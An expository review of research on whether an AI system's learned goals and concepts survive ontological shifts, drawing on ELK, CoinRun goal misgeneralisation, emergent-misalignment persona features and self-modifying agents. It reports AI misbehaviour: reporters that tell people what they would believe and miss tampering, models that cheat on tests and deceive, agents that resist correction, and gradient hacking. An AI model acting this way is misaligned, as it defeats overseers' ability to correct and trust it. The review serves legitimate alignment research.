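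*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between images and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. These results are a good reason to doubt that the trend has stopped, but they don't resolve the objection about coarseness, because each test again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours.

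Whether networks appear to converge also depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects similarity scores for the agreement that unrelated networks of the same size would show. The correction largely removed the growth in a global measure but left the growth in shared neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such measures in a lattice from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis requires agreement on the strongest measures, but shared neighbours are evidence of agreement only on the weaker ones.

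#### Relations between concepts

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give a reason to expect the gap to last. They prove that a linear map can carry one set of concept vectors exactly onto another only if every linear relation in the first also holds in the second. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one model, it must do so in the other. Matching analogies are not enough. Let one model represent four concepts as

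1, 2, 3, 4

and another represent them as

(1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2).

In each model, subtracting the first concept from the second gives the same result as subtracting the third from the fourth. But the fourth concept is four times the first only in the first model, so no linear map connects the two models.

Gideoni and colleagues tested which relations real models share by collecting pictures for 746 concepts from a standard set of word analogies. Text models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that the mismatch comes from the data, so scale alone will not remove it.

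Some of that mismatch is unsurprising, since photographs do not show that Paris is to France as London is to the United Kingdom. The theorem also covers only linear maps, while Alice may use any function to translate from Bob's latent. A gap between image and text models does not contradict Wentworth and Lorell, because the two kinds of model predict different observations. Models that learn from the same kind of data are more like Alice and Bob, and the evidence that they converge is stronger. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates between the vector spaces of different text models without any matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) does something similar for vectors derived from different people's brain scans, though all the vectors came from the same type of encoder, which may account for some of the similarity.

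Convergence might also have causes other than a shared reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a better account of what determines a representation's content. Two networks can also agree with each other and differ from people. The results so far make it plausible that broad categories will translate, but they are much weaker evidence that fine boundaries will. Those boundaries matter when a goal depends on carbon-14 or on who counts as a person.

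### How alien an AI's concepts may be

Wentworth nevertheless expects most human concepts to translate into the ontology of a powerful AI without an extremely long description, a view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributes most of a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and pessimistic writer on AI risk, to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had described the contents of an AI's mind as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

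On Wentworth's account, if human concepts had no faithful translation into a system's ontology, the system could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the instructions meant. Even a system that wanted to keep humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fit that version but took fewer resources.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping than the phrase Wentworth quotes. He expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, such as "electron". He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much less in reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. An AI that has nothing like human effort may have no such category. Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept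 correction, as heavily reflective.

One commenter objects that human values are also facts about humans, so an AI that predicts people well would benefit from representing what they want, and even what they would come to want after more thought. The commenter adds that this representation need not influence the AI's own goals. Another commenter doubts that people's values are coherent enough to extend to very unfamiliar circumstances.

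To apply the theorem to human values, we could treat a person's behaviour on two different days as *X*₁ and *X*₂. The person's values might explain much of what the days have in common. But a single day's behaviour rarely reveals someone's values, so it is doubtful that the redundancy condition holds. Longer periods would reveal more, but they would also give the values time to change. The theorem therefore offers much better support for translating "temperature" or "electron" than for translating human values.

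Yudkowsky also suspects their larger disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen concept at all. Wentworth replies that they probably agree on this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a translation exists, training may find something else that looks like it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the example of a security system that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

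To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The designers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two quite different reporters would do equally well on those.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the room. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

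| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Robber takes it after faking the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so their loss is the same and does not favor the honest one. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the honest reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes.

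Knowing that a concept is a natural latent does not solve this problem. If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent, the theorem implies that the direct translator exists. But the human simulator is also a function of the predictor's state, and the theorem does not help ensure that training produces the direct translator instead.

#### Better data

One remedy is to add cases that separate the two. A trusted person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people and then provide the correct label. But a reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. It would pass this test and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict may take fewer resources than training one to explain, so people could still understand less than the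 predictor does.

Alternatively, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could no longer label anything except the video. The problem then becomes one of ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues are less worried about a neat change of physics than about a messy ontology that people would not recognise as made of abstractions.

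Better data improved von Klinski and colleagues' probes for false statements. The researchers knew the facts in that work, but nobody knows them in the difficult cases of translating between ontologies.

#### Penalties

Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only while the translator's list of correspondences is shorter than the simulator's model of human reasoning. That model has a fixed size, and the list becomes longer than it if the predictor is large enough. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more hopeful because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

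A third penalty applies to reporters that can't answer until the predictor has produced its final output. The fact that the diamond is gone should be available before the predictor has worked out the whole video, which the simulator needs. But this fails if a skilled robber first ensures that nobody will distrust the camera and only then decides whether to steal. What people will believe is settled before the robber makes that decision, so a reporter penalized for answering late would answer from their beliefs.

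The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar exchange about competition entries. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, as honest answers should. The human simulator can meet this requirement by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities consistent with the video whenever a person would be uncertain.

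These arguments come from a deliberately strict method, in which one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. A newer proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good the evaluator is. After training, the model is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any in its training, which is again a step from easy cases to hard ones.

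### Whether the search can be automated

Flint and Miles argue in *implications of automated ontology identification* that no fully automatic method could take this step with a guarantee of safety. They define an automated ontology identifier as a procedure that receives a predictor and correct answers to a yes-or-no question on a limited set of easy cases, and returns a reporter that meets two requirements:

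- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- Generalisation: it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

Such a procedure could extend its own training data. Any new "yes" is certain to be correct, so the designers can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the procedure again. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. The designers would then have built, from a few easy examples, an oracle that applies the concept correctly in any situation.

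Flint and Miles find this absurd, because extending a concept to strange situations depends on what people value. They imagine a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. Determining which change matters requires information about human purposes, but the easy cases contain only answers to factual questions. Flint and Miles conclude that the procedure is probably impossible, though they have no formal proof.

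Several replies object to the iteration. One commenter gives the example of a classifier for short, simple articles that learns in each round to ignore one more space at the end of a text. It handles new cases in every round but never learns to classify a long article that has no spaces to remove. Improving forever therefore doesn't mean eventually covering every case. Flint and Miles accept this and suggest requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger assumption.

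Others point out that repetition cannot create information. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every justified conclusion from the original examples, so labelling new cases with those conclusions adds nothing. The response is that the rounds may be steps in one long calculation. The outcome depends on how much the easy examples imply, which the general rule doesn't determine.

The demand for certainty is the weakest part of the definition. If each round has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of a hundred rounds without an error is only 37%. Flint and Miles propose combining reporters that use different sensors to make errors rarer, but a commenter objects that these reporters may make the same mistakes. Another commenter suggests lowering confidence as the procedure moves away from its examples. The paradox then disappears, because it arose from treating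 guesses as equal to the original answers.

A reporter could also answer "ambiguous". A planner that accepts only a clear "yes" could then keep the diamond safe without deciding whether diamond dust counts as a diamond. This approach could fail for the mirror-image dog. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about a dog with healthy organs, and would have no reason to ask whether it could still eat. To flag the case as ambiguous, the reporter would need some information about why people want healthy dogs.

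## Checking whether a learned goal survives

De Blanc's procedure starts from a utility function that somebody wrote down, which a trained network doesn't have. Its designers choose a reward or a set of examples, and training finds weights that do well on them. The learned goal, which is what the system actually pursues, may differ from what training rewarded, and nobody specified the concepts behind it. To find out whether a learned goal has survived an ontological shift, a researcher has to infer both the goal and its concepts from behaviour and activations, before and after the shift.

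### A two-by-two test

A researcher can compare a system before and after a change, such as further training, to check whether the concept that matters to the goal still covers the same things and whether the system still acts as if it had the same goal.

| | Behaviour kept | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation kept** | The goal has probably survived, at least in situations like those tested | The system uses the same concepts to pursue something else, or can no longer pursue the old goal |
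| **Representation changed** | The goal has carried over to the new concepts, or the tests missed the cases where old and new concepts disagree | The shift may have changed the goal, or something else changed both |

A concept that has only moved to another direction should count as kept, so the researcher has to compare what the concept covers as well as where the network stores it. Behavioural tests have to include situations where the old goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. For example, if the diamond maximizer stops counting carbon-14 as carbon, it will build the same diamonds as before until someone offers it carbon-14. When both representation and behaviour have changed, restoring the old representation and checking whether the old behaviour returns would help show whether the change in representation caused the change in behaviour.

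A model's goal can change even if its representation of that goal and its behaviour both seem to stay the same. Richard Ngo, who writes on AI alignment, points out in *Value systematization* that a model could come to treat good behaviour as a means to some other goal. Its representation of good behaviour might hardly change, and the model might act no differently until it had a chance to pursue the other goal.

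The best-known experiments cover only parts of this test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes future work that would track representations and behaviour together throughout harmful fine-tuning, with harmless fine-tuning for comparison. This suggests that nobody had yet published the full comparison, at least for emergent misalignment.

### Going right instead of getting the coin

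CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified.

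To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path *τ*. The first averages over the goals *R* that the agent might have,

*p*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*),

where *η*(*R*) is the prior probability of each goal. The second averages in the same way over policies that pursue no goal. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low but the first explanation makes its path more probable. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that wandered when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for large environments.

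Even within one agent, the actor and the critic seem to have learned different goals. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

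In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. During training, "yellow" and "line" had always applied to the same object, just as two descriptions applied to the third place in de Blanc's corridor. The reward therefore didn't determine whether the agent should pursue the color or the shape.

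More varied training helps, but the designers have to know which features to separate. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

CoinRun doesn't test an ontological shift, because the network's weights stayed the same when the coin moved. The learned goal probably stayed the same too, and the new levels showed that it had never been the intended one. Researchers need to check whether a system learned the intended goal before they test whether the learned goal survives a shift. Otherwise, they could blame the shift for a goal that was wrong from the start.

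#### Concept extrapolation on the same game

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried concept extrapolation on this problem in *CoinRun*. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward. An algorithm called ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose the second by picking one of two pictures, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards.

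| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent version | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Version with a human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline may come only from avoiding obstacles. The other results show that unlabelled images can help separate two goals that training did not distinguish, but even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The standard agent also had no extra training on the new levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. ACE is proprietary and the paper describes it only in outline, so the result is hard to check. Both candidate goals relied on things already visible in the training images, and extending a goal to a concept that the network lacks would be harder.

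### Emergent misalignment and persona features

In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models then behaved badly on general questions too. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. The educational control suggests that the models learned from what the flawed code implied about its writer as well as from the code itself.

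In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. Because a reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written example, they suggest that training may draw on a representation of bad behaviour that the model already has.

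To look for one, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm. Some reasoning models produced text about taking on a "bad boy" persona before they answered.

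The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely to give the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning reduces the loss by amplifying that character, which also amplifies its other habits. Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said that a character who is malicious about Python code but ethical about everything else would be strange, and that a generally bad character is more probable given what the model has read.

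The toxic persona does not explain all of the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

#### Were the concepts the same?

These experiments seem to belong in the cell where the representation stays and the behaviour changes, but the evidence that the representation stayed is indirect. The team used one fixed dictionary for both models, which assumes that its features mean the same in each. They expected this to hold because the fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest crosscoders for longer training. Steering along the same direction had similar effects before and after fine-tuning, which supports the assumption but doesn't show that the toxic persona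 still covers the same cases.

A model's representations can also show signs of misalignment before its behaviour does. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the models scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

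Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse. After a model trained on insecure code took 35 small training steps on secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

#### The state of the evidence in 2026

Later work gives reason to doubt such quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate realignment at first, but most of it depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were equal, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. It is unclear whether OpenAI's result has the same cause.

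Evans also warned that common remedies may hide misalignment without removing it. His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that those containing fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked the same question about the maritime industry. Ordinary tests would have shown no change in its behaviour.

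The persona account has held up in other models, with qualifications. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering single features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on bad data amplified features for deception and manipulation, and suppressed features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. To find out where the bad personas come from, the researchers fine-tuned models on human-written documents associated with these features. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did, so the format of the examples matters as well as their content.

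Similar behaviour can also come from different internal changes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* contrasts erosion, in which a model drifts back towards its state before alignment training, with amplification of a particular direction. The two differ in the geometry of the activations. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. The model used the persona direction when they adjusted only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. Persona features are thus unlikely to explain every case, and researchers cannot tell from a behavioural score which kind of change has occurred.

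*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes training a model on harmful data while an extra objective preserves its ability to answer questionnaires as many different characters. If the assistant still became harmful, but the differences between characters and the geometry of the model's representations stayed close to the original, then switching to another character would be enough to explain the change.

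### When an agent would preserve its own goal

In the experiments so far, people make the changes to a system. An agent able to modify itself might have its own reasons to keep or change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that at each step can act on the world and choose the utility function or policy (a rule for choosing actions) it will use next. The utility function assigns each history of actions and percepts a number from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor *γ*.

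Whether an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates a modification. In an invented example, the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, so a steady utility of *c* per step has a discounted total of *c*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*c*. A chess-playing agent expects 0.6 per step if it keeps its utility function. It could instead install a function that always returns 1, but it would then play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by the original function.

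| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to replacing its goal because it does not foresee how that would affect its own play, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

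Everitt and colleagues prove this last result in general. Let *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) be the value, by the original utility function, of taking action *a* after history *h*. If a realistic agent's first policy *π*₁ is optimal, then for every later policy *π*ₜ and every history that the agent actually reaches,

*Q*₁(*h*, *π*ₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, *π*₁(*h*)).

The agent may rewrite itself, but only into versions that choose actions that are equally good by the original standard. The proof is by contradiction. If a new policy chose a worse action after some percept that could occur, adopting it would lower the expected value, so an agent following an optimal policy would not adopt it.

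The theorem assumes that the original utility function stays meaningful. The function takes actions and percepts as inputs, and these remain the same kind of thing whatever the agent comes to believe about the world, so an ontological shift cannot leave the function undefined. AIXI avoids translation in the same way and has the same weakness. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not stop the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports its wins.

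Suppose instead that the utility function applied to states of the agent's world-model, as the diamond maximizer's does. After a shift, the agent would have to translate the function into its new model. It could count carbon-14 as carbon or not, and either translation would agree with the original function wherever that function applied. Wanting to preserve the original function therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either translation. The theorem would protect the goal only after the agent had decided what the goal means.

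The agent might then protect a bad translation of its goal from correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, and the same reasoning applies to a translation.

Networks don't normally choose how training changes them, but a model might try to influence the result. In *Value systematization*, Ngo imagines a model that works out which new values would best unify its current ones, so that training will build its conclusions into its weights. Ngo classifies this as gradient hacking. If the model's current values were bad, this reasoning could help entrench them.

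### Whether better understanding changes values

People disagree about whether ontological shifts tend to change values. Ngo suspects that few human values would fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology. One example in *which values are stable under ontology* is a dislike of betting. Every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, and someone who fully accepts this may find it hard to keep "no betting" as a value. Ngo thinks human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as stand-ins for reproductive success. The concepts in these rules are messy and hard to keep caring about once someone understands them deeply.

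One commenter rejects the example because buying groceries carries little risk and betting carries a lot. The distinction between them still makes sense even if a broader category includes both. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that real values survive every shift, since people did not stop valuing one another when they learned that they consist of atoms. On this view, someone who loses their faith changes their beliefs about what exists but keeps their values, just as a child who expected a cake and finds none still values cake.

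Ruthenis suggests that values could be defined as whatever survives such shifts. That would make the claim true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Another reply describes a hypothetical robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that no being in its universe can have any. Ruthenis accepts that the universe would be worthless to this robot. Its values would survive, but they would no longer give it a reason to do one thing rather than another.

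Physics students are a more everyday counterexample, because quantum mechanics gives them a radically different account of matter and they go on caring about the same people and pursuits. Those who expect goals to drift can reply that losing a religion often does change what people want, and that a vastly more intelligent system would go through many more shifts, some of which would affect its goals. The physics example can't test the effect of such a large gain in intelligence. But if goals change only after a huge gain in intelligence, the gain may change the ontology and the goals separately, without one causing the other. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by changing a system's concepts while keeping its abilities about the same.

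The students' case is also an easy test because, as Dai observed, people keep their everyday ontology and use physics only where it improves a prediction. The example shows that goals can survive when the old concepts remain available, but not whether they survive when a network overwrites its old concepts during training.

The same shift can affect similar people differently. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both reject coercion and then come to see the mind as a set of parts that can pressure one another. One decides that the rule covers only coercing other people. The other decides that it also covers internal coercion, and gives the moral part less power over the rest. Their values were nearly the same before the shift, and nothing in the new view of the mind favours either choice.

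*Value systematization* describes one way values could change without any of their concepts disappearing. An agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as utilitarians do when they reduce many moral intuitions to concern for welfare. The pressure towards simplicity competes with the pressure to keep existing values. An AI that valued curiosity and access to tools might end up valuing power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up trying to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

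How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses, so a new ontology can change which broad value is simplest. Values can also narrow. An AI that values resources in general might come to value only money if it trains where money is the only resource. Ngo presents all this as a sketch and has no experiments to support it. Ngo also gives reasons to expect slow change, such as the small steps of gradient descent and developers' preference for reliable behaviour.

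Physics may be a poor guide in any case, because few goals refer to particles. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers concepts that designers do use in goals. Suppose they train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its actual reasoning, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. "Consent" could split similarly if users approve actions only because the system has cultivated their trust. Spizzirri argues that new preference data cannot solve this, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people can draw the new distinction and use it to label examples. But someone has to notice the split first, and a system could pass a behavioural test written before then with explanations that are clear but unfaithful.
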